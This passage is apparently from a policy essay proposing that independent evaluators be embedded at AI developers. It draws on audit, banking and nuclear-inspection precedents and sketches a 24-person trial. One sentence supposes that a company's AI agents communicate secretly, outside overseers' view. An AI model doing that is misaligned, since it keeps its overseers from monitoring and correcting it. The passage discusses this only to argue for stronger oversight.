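Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also come to adopt their views. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues analysed, auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Banking offers a closer parallel, because American supervisors keep permanent teams at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its supervision, which found its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

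The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used embedded inspectors for decades. It stations its own employees at every working nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years. The plant's owner cannot choose, pay or dismiss them. Evaluators whom an AI developer invites in and can ask to leave also work on site, but without these safeguards.

Auditors also do not need to be embedded at a developer to answer questions that outsiders can answer with enough queries, such as whether a model treats two groups differently. Embedded evaluators would be most useful for internal models, security, and safety decisions, where an outsider may not know that there is anything to examine.

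A trial is feasible because placing four evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the accord would require only 24 people. An outside body should employ the evaluators for a fixed term, and a separate team should repeat some of their tests. The evaluators would also need the right to report serious dangers directly to a public authority. Under the current accord, an embedded evaluator who found that a company's agents had been communicating secretly would report to a committee of that company's board.
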